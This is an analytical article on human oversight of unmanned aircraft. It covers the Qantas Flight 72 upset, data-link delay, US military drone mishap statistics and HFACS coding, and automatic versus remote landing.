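# Human oversight of aircraft with no one on board

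## What a crew on board does, and what replaces it

An unmanned aircraft has no one on board. Either a remote pilot flies it, or its own software flies it while someone on the ground monitors it. Some weigh a few kilograms and carry parcels. The US Air Force's Global Hawk, a reconnaissance aircraft, has a wider wingspan than a Boeing 737 and can stay up for more than a day. In *Human Factors in Accidents Involving Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, a conference talk from a NASA flight research centre, Merlin said that many people control, operate and maintain these aircraft, however autonomous the machine. Merlin called it a misunderstanding to think that humans have little to do with them, an idea the word "unmanned" gives people.

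In an airliner, the people who would catch a fault sit within arm's reach of the controls. The crew of an unmanned aircraft sit at a console, possibly on another continent, and during parts of some flights nobody is watching. How much this matters, if at all, depends on what the people on board were contributing.

Oversight is the ability to notice that a machine is in error, diagnose the error and correct it in time. A pilot can easily manage one of these steps and fail at another, for example by sensing that something is wrong without knowing what, by knowing exactly what is wrong but having no switch that fixes it, or by getting everything right a minute too late. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) reviewed 20 incident records and five accident reports for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and found that crews struggle with nearly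 the same three steps: recognising a problem, diagnosing it and managing it.

### What being there contributes

Noticing is where a body in the cockpit helps most obviously. Merlin quotes a remote pilot on the difference: "It was like I had lost four of my five senses." That pilot had one forward camera, could not hear the engine or feel the aircraft accelerate, and would not have smelled a fuel leak or an electrical fire. Some of the cues are subtler than smoke. Airline pilots whom NASA researchers interviewed for Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, described watching for a change in the "feel" of the controls, since an odd weight on them might mean that the fuel is out of balance. (Bodily cues can also mislead. A pilot in cloud can feel level while the aircraft is banking, which is why instructors teach pilots to trust the instruments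 over the inner ear.)

To diagnose a problem, the crew can compare instruments that draw on separate sensors, look out at a wing, or send a colleague back to the cabin to see what happened. To correct it, they have the controls, switches and circuit breakers. A breaker is crude but very general, because it cuts the power to a misbehaving unit whether or not any designer foresaw the problem. Merlin's remote pilots worked through a keyboard, a trackball and pull-down menus, and found it hard to remember which screen held which control. Remote pilots can also operate only what is connected to the radio, and their commands take longer to arrive than an on-board pilot's.

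A pilot on board also has a strong reason to pay attention, because they could die in a crash. This contribution is the hardest to measure. Being on board can also make the pilot less effective, because an emergency can frighten them, injure them or throw them about. A remote pilot is not affected in these ways, or at least not for the same reasons.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers and 12 crew when its flight computers twice pushed the nose down. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated for three years, and its *In-flight upset* (2011) gives the sequence of events to the second.

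The aircraft carried three identical sensor units that measured its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The wing stalls if this angle is too large, so the flight computers used the measurement to protect the aircraft. They compared all three values and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those two jumped well away from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds instead. This worked very well except when a single unit produced false spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

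At 0440:26 Universal Time, in clear weather at 37,000 feet, the first unit began sending spikes in all its measurements. Two seconds later the autopilot disconnected and the captain began flying by hand. Warnings for stalling and for flying too fast both sounded, an unusual combination. The speed and height on the captain's display were fluctuating, but the first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady, so he flew by those. He tried the second autopilot for 15 seconds, then switched it off. The first officer was on a rest break, and the captain asked the second officer to call him back.

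That call was still in progress at 0442:27, two minutes and one second after the fault began, when the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds and lost 150 feet. It then responded normally, having descended 690 feet in total before it began to regain height. The manoeuvre threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling and injured at least 110 passengers and nine crew members, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed at 0445:08. The crew diverted to Learmonth, a coastal airfield in Western Australia, and landed at 0532.

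According to the ATSB, each nose-down command lasted about two seconds and ended before the computers acted on the captain's input. The investigators thought it very unlikely that this design flaw could have produced a worse outcome than it did. Their account doesn't support the claim in the trade publication AIN (2017) that only the captain's extensive experience kept the flight from crashing into the sea. The captain does deserve credit for the recovery. He reacted promptly and pulled by the right amount, where a startled pilot could easily have pulled too hard and thrown people about again.

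The crew noticed the pitch-down within seconds and could tell it was not turbulence, because the movement was abrupt but smooth and purely in pitch. They corrected what they could. The captain trimmed the aircraft by hand, the second officer controlled the cabin pressure manually during the descent, and they planned to brake manually because the automatic brakes had a fault.

The crew never diagnosed the fault. Switching off the air-data half of the faulty unit with a button on the overhead panel would have prevented the first pitch-down. But the crew received no message instructing them to do this and had no procedure for the situation, and the ATSB judged it unreasonable to expect most crews to work it out in two minutes. Nearly 14 minutes after the first pitch-down, the crew telephoned the airline's maintenance staff in Sydney by satellite. The engineers there could read the aircraft's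 fault messages as it transmitted them, and noticed that the first sensor unit seemed common to the faults. They eventually suggested switching off one of the flight computers instead, which the crew did, but the warnings continued.

The same failure occurred on two other flights. In September 2006, a crew on the same aircraft switched the air data off after 30 minutes, when they noticed an intermittent fault light. In December 2008, two months after the accident, the failure occurred on another Qantas A330. Airbus had issued a procedure by then, and the crew switched the air data off in 28 seconds. Their aircraft never pitched down. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm so that it no longer depends on the crew acting quickly.

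### How often crews step in

Qantas 72 was the only event of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, but ordinary malfunctions are more common. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a joint panel of the FAA and the aviation industry, used records from trained observers who sit in the cockpit on normal flights. Malfunctions were a threat the crew had to manage on 20% of those flights, and bad weather was a threat on almost 60%. Only one flight in ten went as the crew had originally planned and entered it in the flight computer.

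Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, put the first of these figures more strongly, saying that 20% of flights have malfunctions "requiring flight crew intervention". This repeats the panel's number and is not a separate measurement. In his slides, Holbrook applied it to the 244 million jet departures airlines made worldwide from 2007 to 2016, during which they had 388 accidents. He got about 310 failures by assuming human error played a part in 80% of the accidents, and about 48.8 million successes by assuming crews managed malfunctions on 20% of the other flights.

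The 48.8 million figure is only a thought experiment. It holds only if the observed flights resemble all the others, and it is a count of malfunctions managed, not accidents averted. Many of those faults would have done no harm even if the crew had done nothing. Nobody seems to know how many accidents crews prevent. Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, who ran a joint NASA and FAA test in a Boeing 737-800 simulator, noted that there is little or no data on this, whereas the crew is listed as a causal factor in over 60% of fatal accidents to large transport aircraft.

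Still, Holbrook and colleagues are right about the direction of the bias. They cite the wartime statistician Abraham Wald, who saw that bullet holes in returning bombers marked the places where a bomber could survive a hit. Accidents are the flights on which the crew's oversight failed or was not enough, so investigators who study only accidents miss the flights that crews saved. The working group's figures are consistent with this. Malfunctions appeared in over half of the major incidents it reviewed, where the crew generally avoided an accident, and in 15% of the accidents. In some of the incidents, the crew had no checklist for the failure and relied on general knowledge and airmanship. Operators told the group that such failures may be growing more common as aircraft systems become more tightly connected.

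The same panel also has plenty of evidence that having pilots on board does not guarantee safety. In over half of the accidents it reviewed, pilots were "out of the control loop", peripheral to the flying and unready to take over. Mishandling of the controls was a factor in more than 60%. Two of the five accidents that Chandra and colleagues studied, Lion Air 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in 2019, resemble Qantas 72 except in their outcome. Bad angle-of-attack data led software to push the nose down repeatedly, and everyone on both aircraft died even though the crews were at the controls.

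### What stands in for the crew

The remote pilot works at a ground control station, which holds the consoles, displays and radios for flying or supervising the aircraft. The station may be a shelter with a stick, throttle and pedals, or a laptop. Either way, the pilot learns only what the aircraft's sensors measure and the radio transmits. The pilot sees a rough-running engine as a number on the screen, and only if the aircraft has a vibration sensor and the station displays its reading. Much of what the pilot can notice therefore depends on choices that designers made years earlier.

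The data link is the radio or satellite connection that carries commands from the station to the aircraft and data back. A direct radio link needs line of sight. If the station's antenna is on a 10-metre mast, an aircraft flying at 3,000 metres drops below the radio horizon at roughly 240 kilometres, or sooner if there are hills. The delay on a direct link is typically a few tenths of a second or less. The signal takes less than a thousandth of a second to travel 240 kilometres, so nearly all the delay comes from the electronics at each end, mostly from compressing and displaying video.

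The signal usually goes by satellite when the aircraft is beyond the horizon. A geostationary satellite sits about 35,800 kilometres up. A signal takes 0.24 seconds to travel up to it and back down, so an operator waits at least 0.48 seconds to see the result of a command. Encoding, encryption and ground networks add to this delay, and the total is usually estimated at one to two seconds for military aircraft controlled from another continent. Low-orbit satellites, a few hundred kilometres up, remove most of the travel time but not the processing time.

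An aircraft approaching a runway at 100 knots on the standard three-degree slope covers 51 metres per second. If the total delay is 1.5 seconds, it flies 77 metres and sinks 4 metres after something goes wrong before even an instantaneous reaction could take effect. If the pilot takes one second to react, the figures become 129 metres and nearly 7 metres. This hardly matters at cruising height, but just above a runway it determines how the landing goes.

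Delay also makes people overcorrect. The pilot moves the stick, sees no response, moves it further, and then both inputs take effect. Qantas 72 did not respond to its captain for two seconds, which is about the delay a pilot on a slow satellite link has with every input. On that flight, controlling the aircraft remotely might have made little difference at first, since the computers would not have accepted an earlier command anyway. But a remote pilot could not have felt the aircraft move, and might not have had the two healthy sets of instruments if the designers had sent only one set down the link to save bandwidth.

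Onboard automation handles tasks that cannot wait for commands over the data link. It keeps the aircraft level, holds its speed and prevents stalls, and on many types it also flies the take-off and landing. If the link fails (known as "lost link"), the aircraft follows a lost-link profile, a route and set of actions that someone programmed in advance. All of this is a kind of oversight by people who are no longer present when it operates, as the Airbus angle-of-attack protection was.

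The last substitute for a crew on board is additional people on the ground. A ground station can hold a second pilot, a sensor operator and a mission commander, with engineers nearby and a new shift due in a few hours. That is more help than the Qantas captain had with two colleagues and a satellite phone.

How much the remote pilot does varies widely with the level of automation. Crews of the Predator, a US military aircraft that entered service in the 1990s, landed it by hand, using a stick and a video picture. With more automation, the pilot sets a heading, height and speed, and the autopilot moves the control surfaces. With still more, the pilot enters a route and the aircraft follows it, which is roughly how Global Hawk crews work, using a keyboard and mouse. The pilot's job is then supervisory control, which means setting goals for an automated machine, monitoring it and stepping in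 when needed, rather than steering it. Stepping in may include an override, a command that disables an automatic action or safeguard. One person may supervise several aircraft, but only as many as they can pay attention to.

Supervisory control largely solves the delay problem, because a command such as "climb to 5,000 feet" works just as well if it arrives a second late. But a supervisor has less feel for the aircraft and less practice at flying it. The Qantas crew were supervisors too, even though they were on board. An autopilot had been flying their aircraft for more than two and a half hours when the sensor failed. The working group's pilots who were out of the loop were also all sitting in cockpits. Distance and automation are separate changes that tend to occur together, and an accident to an unmanned aircraft may owe more to automation than to distance.

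### Two answers

One answer is that distance weakens oversight, and the best argument for it is the possibility of failures that nobody foresaw. A person on board can use all their senses and reach many switches, while a remote pilot has only the information and controls that someone thought to provide. Airbus had used peer review, a formal safety assessment, simulation and testing on the A330's flight controls, and none of them found the flaw. A ground station designed with the same care would presumably have made no provision for that flaw either, and nobody would have been on board to feel the nose drop.

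The other answer is that taking the crew off moves oversight to designers, planners, automation and teams on the ground. The best reason for it is the 28 seconds. The captain and second officer could not diagnose the fault in the two minutes before the first pitch-down, and the crew still had no diagnosis after the first officer came back. Engineers on the ground, who had weeks to work on the problem, wrote a procedure that let the next crew deal with it almost immediately, and then removed the flaw from the software. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish real-time correction of an AI system's single outputs from the slower work of developers who study many cases and redesign the system, and from the work of compliance staff who enforce the rules. They also warn of arrangements that make a person responsible for preventing harm without giving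 them the means to do it, so oversight can be reassigned on paper without anyone being able to carry it out.

Each answer implies a different kind of accident. If distance weakens oversight, there should be crashes in which a person on board would have felt, smelled or reached something that nobody on the ground could, and no one else made up for it. If oversight moves, people should be making and catching the decisive mistakes elsewhere, in a planner's route, a programmer's threshold, a maintenance log or the layout of a console. A single crash can show both, and then it is useful to ask which missing information or action somebody could have supplied from the ground.

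## What mishap statistics say about causes

Most public statistics on crashes of large unmanned aircraft come from the US military, whose investigators record what they think caused each serious accident. Several groups of researchers have tallied these findings, and their estimates of how often people were at fault range from 17% to 80%. The groups studied different aircraft and years, but much of the spread comes from how they counted.

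### Mishap classes and HFACS

The US military calls an accident a mishap and grades it by severity. The most serious grade, Class A, covers mishaps that cause a death or permanent total disability, destroy an aircraft or cost more than a set threshold. That threshold has risen from $1 million for accidents up to 2006 (Nullmeyer, Herz and colleagues, *Birds of Prey*, 2007) to $2 million (Jaussi and Hoffmann, *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates*, 2018) and then $2.5 million (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*, 2026). Classes B, C and D cover progressively less costly accidents and less severe injuries. Safety staff usually express the rate as mishaps per 100,000 flight hours.

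Investigators classify the human causes with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell based it on James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when holes in several layers of defence line up. The lowest of its four levels covers unsafe acts, meaning the operator's errors and violations. The second covers preconditions, such as a confusing display or poor communication within the crew. The third covers supervision, and the fourth covers organisational influences such as procurement and official procedures. The original version divides these levels into 19 categories, and the Defense Department's version adds finer codes below those. Investigators can assign many codes to one mishap.

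An accident in Nevada in June 2016 illustrates what the coding involves. A new crew had just taken over an MQ-9 Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, from another crew. The aircraft was at 8,500 feet, and the new crew did not realise that the autopilot's minimum altitude was set to 9,000. When they unknowingly activated that setting, the aircraft began to climb. The pilot thought this was a malfunction and took manual control with a command that also disabled the stall protection, then went back to the handover checklist and missed the stall warnings. The sensor operator noticed the stall and told the pilot, who added power but did not carry out the recovery procedure.

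According to Jaussi and Hoffmann, the investigation board gave this a single code, "task misprioritization", which is an unsafe act. They also point out that the pilot couldn't feel the aircraft slowing, as a pilot on board might have. One could also reasonably blame the design of the console, which lets a single command remove the stall protection. All three explanations fit the facts, and they place the error at different levels of HFACS.

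### From 17% to 60%

A 2003 reliability study by the Office of the Secretary of Defense attributed 17% of unmanned aircraft mishaps to human error, compared with about 85% of manned ones. The study discussed two possible explanations. Automation might have reduced human error by taking over work that pilots used to get wrong. Or people might have been making as many errors as ever, but engines and flight controls failed so often that human error accounted for a smaller share of mishaps.

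Multiplying human error's share of mishaps by the overall mishap rate gives a rough estimate of how often it caused them. Nullmeyer and colleagues quote a rate of 32 mishaps per 100,000 hours for the Predator up to fiscal 2003, and slightly under two for the whole Air Force. The 2003 study attributed 16% of the Predator's failures to human error, which implies about five human-error mishaps per 100,000 hours. For the Air Force, human error's share was 85%, which implies about 1.7. Human-error mishaps were therefore about three times as frequent on the Predator, despite making up a much smaller share of the total. Mishaps from all other causes were about 90 times as frequent (27 against 0.3).

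These figures come from different studies with different definitions, so the ratios are only approximate, but they are strong evidence against the first explanation. The second fits much better, though it implies equal human-error rates, and the Predator's was higher. The Predator was a new aircraft, while most of the Air Force's other aircraft were mature, so the difference doesn't mean that remote crews were three times as careless.

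Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable (2005), in *U.S. Military Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Mishaps*, found a much higher human share. Two raters used HFACS to code 221 mishaps from fiscal 1994 to 2003, across all the services. Human factors in operations contributed to 60.2% of the mishaps, with shares of 79.1% in the Air Force, 62.2% in the Navy and Marines and 39.2% in the Army. Mechanical failure was the sole cause in 31.7%. Nullmeyer and colleagues give the study's total for human factors as 68%, so the remaining 8% presumably involved human factors outside operations, such as maintenance.

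The services flew different aircraft, so their percentages can't be used to rank them by competence. The overall figure also depends on how many mishaps each service contributed. The percentages are consistent with 34 of 43 mishaps in the Air Force, 20 of 51 in the Army, and 79 of 127 in the Navy and Marines, which would mean that more than half of the sample came from the Navy and Marines.

Most of the gap between 17% and 60% comes from what each study counted. The 2003 study divided failures among their sources, so its shares add up to 100%. Tvaryanas and colleagues counted every mishap in which a human factor played a part, whatever else went wrong. If an engine fails and the crew then mishandles the glide, the first method can record an engine failure while the second records human involvement. Williams, an FAA researcher, also let causes overlap, and in 2004 found human factors in 67%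 of 15 Predator mishaps, aircraft faults in 42% and maintenance in 17%. His data and the 2003 study's data cover many of the same years of Predator flying.

The upper levels of HFACS also cover supervisors, managers and the officials who bought the aircraft, so "60% human factors" doesn't mean that remote pilots caused 60% of the crashes. According to Jaussi and Hoffmann, *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data* (Tvaryanas and Thompson, 2008) describes how the Air Force first acquired the Predator as a technology demonstration and rushed it into service, which affected the design of the ground control station, the technical manuals and the early training. When a pilot presses the wrong key at such a station, the mistake can therefore also reflect a procurement error made several years earlier.

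Remote pilots commit much the same kinds of unsafe acts as other pilots. Shappell and Wiegmann found that skill-based errors were the most common in more than 16,000 manned accidents, followed by decision errors and then perceptual errors. Three studies of the Predator and Reaper found the same order. These categories are very broad, though. Clumsy handling of the stick and a slip in a pull-down menu can both count as skill-based errors, but only the menu slip is specific to a console.

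### The Predator's change of causes

Nullmeyer and colleagues reviewed all 30 Class A mishaps that Air Force Predators had from fiscal 1997 to 2006. The Air Force Safety Center attributed nine of the 15 mishaps in the first seven years to equipment and six to operators. Of the 15 in the last three years, it attributed one to equipment, two to maintenance staff and 12 to operators.

The operators' share therefore doubled, from 40% to 80%. Flight International reported an even sharper reversal, with 12 of the first 15 mishaps due to mechanical causes and 12 of the next 15 due to human ones. These shares must be converted into rates to show whether crews were getting worse, because the total mishap rate more than halved over the same period.

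| | Fiscal 1997–2003 | Fiscal 2004–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Class A mishaps | 15 | 15 |
| Mishaps per 100,000 hours | 23 | under 11 |
| Flight hours implied | about 65,000 | over 136,000 |
| Mishaps attributed to operators | 6 | 12 |
| Operator mishaps per 100,000 hours | 9.2 | under 8.8 |
| Equipment and maintenance mishaps per 100,000 hours | 13.8 | under 2.2 |

By the paper's own figures, the rate of operator mishaps hardly changed. Equipment and maintenance mishaps fell by at least 84%, which alone doubled the operators' share. If engineers keep fixing faults in an aircraft and nothing else changes, the human share of mishaps will approach 100% even though people make no more mistakes than before. This may partly explain why the human share is about 85% in manned aviation.

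The result depends on how investigators classified a handful of crashes. With the Flight International split, only three early mishaps had human causes, so the early rate would be 4.6 per 100,000 hours and the later one nearly twice that. Even with the paper's split, if mishaps occur at random, six in the first period and 12 in the second are compatible with anything from a fall of about 60% in the underlying rate to a rise of about 150%.

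Predator crews also became much less experienced as the program grew. The Air Force flew fewer than 3,000 Predator hours in 1997 and almost 60,000 in 2006. About 60 people a year took its Predator crew-coordination course before 2004, and 216 took it in fiscal 2006. Early pilots had typically completed two or three tours on another aircraft, while later ones averaged one, and at least half of the new sensor operators came directly from basic training. An unchanged error rate per hour would therefore be quite a good result. One possible reason for it is that the equipment misled crews less often. Investigators also named the interface with the equipment as a cause in four of the six early operator mishaps, but named equipment as a cause in only three of the later ones.

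Air & Space Forces Magazine later summarised a talk by Nullmeyer as showing that the Predator's mishap rate was rising, mostly because of human error, which accounted for 83% of recent mishaps. In the 2007 paper, the number of mishaps rose each year while the rate fell, and the two would be easy to confuse in a fleet growing this fast.

Investigators' detailed findings in the 30 cases are more informative than the split between human and mechanical causes. They cited written procedures most often, in 11 mishaps, as a cause or contributor. They cited "channelized attention", which means fixing on one thing and losing track of the rest, in nine, and the functional design of the system in eight. Checklist errors and poor crew coordination each appeared in six, lack of training for the task in five, and automation in four. People away from the console were responsible for the failures in procedures,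 display design and training. In some cases, notices about software changes had not reached the crews.

The extra people on the ground did not always help either. In several of the later mishaps, the pilot failed to respond to the sensor operator. In others, an instructor and a student were unsure which of them had control, and sometimes the crew had no written procedure for dividing tasks while tracing a fault. Until shortly before the paper appeared, crews could not train together in the simulators.

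### One control station, two aircraft

Crews flew the Predator and the Reaper from the same type of ground control station, although the aircraft handle differently and the Reaper is more than four times as heavy. Taranto (2013), in *A Human Factors Analysis of USAF Remotely Piloted Aircraft Mishaps*, treated this as a natural experiment. The two aircraft should show similar patterns of error if errors come mostly from the console, and different patterns if they come mostly from the way each aircraft flies.

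Taranto studied 88 Class A to C mishaps involving human error from 2006 to 2011, using the HFACS codes that the original investigators had assigned. To check these codes, two specialists in aerospace medicine and physiology recoded a sample, and their agreement with the investigators was moderate to good. Taranto then built statistical models to predict from the codes which of the two aircraft was involved. None of the four main HFACS levels helped predict the aircraft, and among the 20 finer categories, only "organizational climate" did. Taranto concluded that requirements for human performance should be based on the control station, not the type of aircraft.

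That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison supports it only modestly. With 88 cases, a real difference of moderate size could easily go undetected. The two aircraft also shared an air force, a training system and many of the same missions, any of which could produce similar errors. A better test would be to fly the same aircraft from two different consoles. Taranto also studied only mishaps with human error, so the comparison can't show how often errors happened on either aircraft.

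### Comparisons with manned aircraft

Tvaryanas and Thompson reported that, in the five years to fiscal 2005, the Air Force lost 14.2 Predators per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 3.0 for the U-2, a manned reconnaissance aircraft, and 1.6 for the A-10 attack aircraft. Jaussi and Hoffmann object that the types were at different stages of their service lives. By the end of that period, the Predator had flown about 141,000 hours in total and the A-10 more than four million. Mishap rates usually fall as engineers fix a new type and crews learn to fly it.

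They instead compared the Reaper with six manned types after each had flown the same total number of hours. The table gives the cumulative rate of Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours at four of their seven comparison points. The U-2, B-1 and F-22 had not flown enough by 2017 to reach all of them.

| Total hours flown | MQ-9 | F-16 | F-15 | A-10 | U-2 | B-1 | F-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
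| 100,000 | 11.5 | 15.2 | 10.6 | 12.6 | 13.3 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| 225,000 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 8.8 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| 506,250 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 4.3 | – |
| 1,139,063 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 | – | – | – |

Jaussi and Hoffmann found a statistically significant difference only with the F-16, which did worse than the Reaper. Their test was an odd choice, as they partly acknowledge, because it treats rates as counts and assumes the points are independent, although each cumulative rate includes all the mishaps in the one before. The raw counts lead to much the same conclusion. Soon after each type passed a million hours, the Reaper had had 39 Class A mishaps, the A-10 44, the F-15 45 and the F-16 73. Luck could easily explain why the A-10 and F-15 had five or six more mishaps than the Reaper, but not why the F-16 had 34 more.

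The more serious objection is that the F-16, F-15 and A-10 reached a million hours in the 1980s, and the Air Force has become safer since. Jaussi and Hoffmann answer that the B-1, U-2 and F-22 data are more recent. Their yearly figures show that from fiscal 2013 to 2017 the Reaper had 26 Class A mishaps in 1.07 million hours, or 2.4 per 100,000. Over the same period, the F-22 had five, a rate of 3.3, and the U-2 and B-1 had one each, for rates of 1.2 and 1.1. The Reaper therefore had a lower rate than the U-2 at equal maturity but a higher one in the same calendar years, although one mishap is a very weak basis for a rate.

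Neither comparison isolates the effect of having no one on board. A Reaper mostly cruises or circles, while a fighter practises violent manoeuvres. A Reaper can also fly all day between take-off and landing, but a fighter may land after two hours, so counting mishaps per flight hour favours the Reaper. Kreuzer, writing in *Air & Space Power Journal* in 2015, preferred to compare the unarmed Predator with the MC-12, a manned reconnaissance aircraft. Jaussi and Hoffmann left the MC-12 out because it is a military version of a business aircraft that had already been flying for decades.

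Still, the results make it hard to argue that remote crews will inevitably crash far more often than crews on board. If crews on the ground notice less and have fewer ways to respond, either something compensates for these disadvantages or their effect is small compared with the effects of differences in engines, missions and maturity.

Mishap rates have fallen a long way since the first Predators. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported 13 Class A mishaps among the Air Force's remotely piloted aircraft in fiscal 2011, or 3.8 per 100,000 hours, below the F-16's rate at the time. The Reaper had ten in fiscal 2015, a rate of 5.0, and four in fiscal 2017, a rate of 1.4. Task & Purpose counted 12 Reapers lost to non-combat accidents in Air Force reports going back to 2021, some through mechanical failure and others through pilots' mistakes. If the fleet kept flying about 290,000 hours a year, as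 it did in 2017, that would be around 0.8 losses per 100,000 hours over five years. The hours are a guess, and the estimate omits Class A mishaps that damaged an aircraft without destroying it.

The manned benchmark, meanwhile, has worsened. The Associated Press, in *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (2025), reported that the Class A mishap rate across the US military was 55% higher in fiscal 2024 than four years earlier. Air & Space Forces Magazine counted 54 Class A aviation mishaps across the services in 2024, the most since 2018. An unmanned type could therefore look better by comparison even if its own rate had not improved.

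### What the records leave out

The cost threshold determines which accidents enter the record. Nullmeyer and colleagues describe the Predator's Class A landing mishaps as mostly bounced landings that broke the landing gear and the sensor ball under the nose. A bounce that caused $1.5 million in damage was a Class A mishap in 2006, but the threshold has since risen, and the same bounce would now count only if it destroyed the aircraft or hurt someone. The number of Class A landing mishaps could therefore fall without any improvement in landing.

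Counts of Class A mishaps, the most serious category, may leave out cheap aircraft. *Human Factors in U.S. Military Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Accidents* (2006) gives the cost of a Shadow, a small Army aircraft, as $325,000, so even the loss of three at once would not have reached the old $1 million threshold. Many unmanned aircraft also have only one engine, so they crash after an engine failure that a twin-engined aircraft could survive. This raises both the number of crashes and the share with mechanical causes, whatever the crew does.

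Commanders also accept risks with an unmanned aircraft that they might not accept with people in it. In March 2013, a Predator over Afghanistan was due to leave its area at 1000 Universal Time because of approaching storms. A base that expected an imminent attack asked for support, and the crew agreed with the weather technician to stay up to 30 minutes longer. Lightning struck close by at 0956. The crew turned for home at 1028, flew into cloud and lost the aircraft, probably to a lightning strike. Jaussi and Hoffmann suggest that being in no physical danger may have influenced the crew. The investigation board found no human factors at all. Staying may have been the right decision, given what was at stake on the ground, but the statistics record only a destroyed Predator. (They leave out aircraft that an enemy shoots down.)

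Investigators also know how the flight ended before they look for errors. Taranto cites the safety researcher David Woods and colleagues, who call the label "human error" prejudicial and argue that it "hides much more than it reveals" about how a system works. An action that looks like an obvious mistake after a crash may have been sensible given the information available at the time, or may be something crews routinely do without harm.

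Raters can also interpret the same findings differently, as Oncu and Yildiz (2014) found in *An Analysis of Human Causal Factors in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Accidents* when they coded three accidents themselves and compared the results with the official coding. They also attributed 65% of 287 causal factors in 68 accidents to people. This is a share of factors, whereas the similar 60.2% reported by Tvaryanas and colleagues is a share of mishaps. An accident with ten human factors and one mechanical fault adds eleven factors to the first measure but only one mishap to the second.

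As with airliners, the largest omission from mishap statistics is errors that a second pilot, a maintenance technician or an automatic protection caught in time. Tvaryanas and Thompson partly filled this gap by adding 41 near misses to 54 Predator mishaps, and found crew failures in 50.5% of the combined set. But near misses enter a database only when someone reports them, and a crew that spots and corrects a wrong altitude setting during a handover has little reason to file a report.

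## Automatic landing compared with landing by a remote pilot

The US services chose different ways to land their unmanned aircraft, creating something close to a natural experiment. A pilot standing beside the runway landed the Navy's Pioneer and the Army's Hunter. Air Force crews landed the Predator from a ground control station, using a camera in its nose. The Army's Shadow and Gray Eagle land automatically. The comparison is imperfect because the aircraft, crews and missions also differed, and one Air Force aircraft, the Global Hawk, landed automatically too.

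### Three ways to land

An external pilot watches the aircraft directly and steers it with a handheld controller like those hobbyists use for model aircraft. After take-off, a second pilot in the ground station takes over, then hands the aircraft back for landing. The external pilot can see the whole aircraft and the runway without any video delay, and can correct a drift as soon as it starts. But steering is harder when the aircraft is flying towards the pilot because left and right are reversed, as Williams (2004) explains in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*. To move an approaching aircraft to their own right, the pilot has to steer left. A pilot who forgets this in the last few seconds makes the drift worse.

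The Predator's pilot sees ahead through a camera on the aircraft with a 30-degree field of view. In Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* (2009), the general whose wing landed Predators at Kandahar compared this to looking through a soda straw. He also said that a Predator low on fuel handled almost like a paper aeroplane in a crosswind. A crew at the airfield took over by local radio for take-off and landing, so satellite delay was not the main problem, but the pilot couldn't feel the aircraft sink. U.S. Air Force investigators found that, in one training accident, neither the student nor the instructor had recognised that the speed was too low before the aircraft dropped and broke its landing gear.

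Correcting an error could also be slow. The stick had no effect while the Predator's autopilot was on, and the pilot had to go through four menus to switch the autopilot off, which took about seven seconds. At its cruising speed of 70 knots, the aircraft travels about 250 metres in that time.

On the Shadow, a small radar beside the runway tracks a transponder on the aircraft, and a computer sends speed, pitch and roll commands to keep the aircraft on the approach path. If a gust pushes it outside set limits, the system breaks off the landing and brings it round for another attempt. The crew in the ground station can do little to notice or correct deviations from the path. According to Williams, they had no view of the aircraft during landing and no picture from its sensors. They relied on an observer outside to tell them when it had touched down, so that they could stop the engine.

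### Mishaps by aircraft type

Williams sorted the services' accident records by cause, and a mishap could have more than one cause. The last row of the table is the number of pilots' landing errors plus the number of landing system failures, divided by the total number of mishaps.

| | Pioneer | Hunter | Predator | Shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing method | External pilot | External pilot | Nose camera | Automatic |
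| Mishaps | 239 | 32 | 12 | 24 |
| Involving human factors | 68 (28%) | 15 (47%) | 8 (67%) | 5 (21%) |
| Pilots' landing errors | 46 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Landing-system failures | – | – | – | 6 |
| Landing errors and failures, share of all mishaps | 19% | 22% | 8% | 25% |

External pilots' landing errors account for about two-thirds of the Pioneer's human-factors cases and nearly half of the Hunter's. Adding their take-off errors brings the totals to 53 of 68 cases for the Pioneer and 10 of 15 for the Hunter. The Shadow, which takes off from a launcher, had no errors of either kind. Its five cases involved alerts, displays, procedures and other people overruling the pilot in control. Each of these categories had two cases, with some cases counted in two categories.

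The Shadow's low figure of 21% leaves out failures of the landing system, which Williams counted separately. Those failures make up about as large a share of Shadow mishaps as hand-landing errors do of Hunter and Pioneer mishaps. Automatic landing may have changed how bad landings were classified more than how often they happened. Nobody can tell from these figures, because they don't include the number of landings.

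The counts are also very small. Five cases out of 24 are compatible with a true share of about 7% to 42%. The Pioneer's share is low partly because aircraft faults figured in 156 of its mishaps, the same effect that once made the Predator's crews look good. The Predator's 12 mishaps were all Class A, while the other records included less costly accidents. Many records were one sentence long, and Williams had to classify them partly by his own judgement.

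In one case, a landing-system failure damaged a Shadow, and its crew sent a command to stop the engine. The aircraft's antenna was broken and never received the command. The same ground station then took control of a second Shadow, which was already on its approach. The stop command was still waiting in the software, so the station sent it to the second aircraft, which also crashed. The crew had skipped checklist items, but the station also did not clearly show that the command was still pending.

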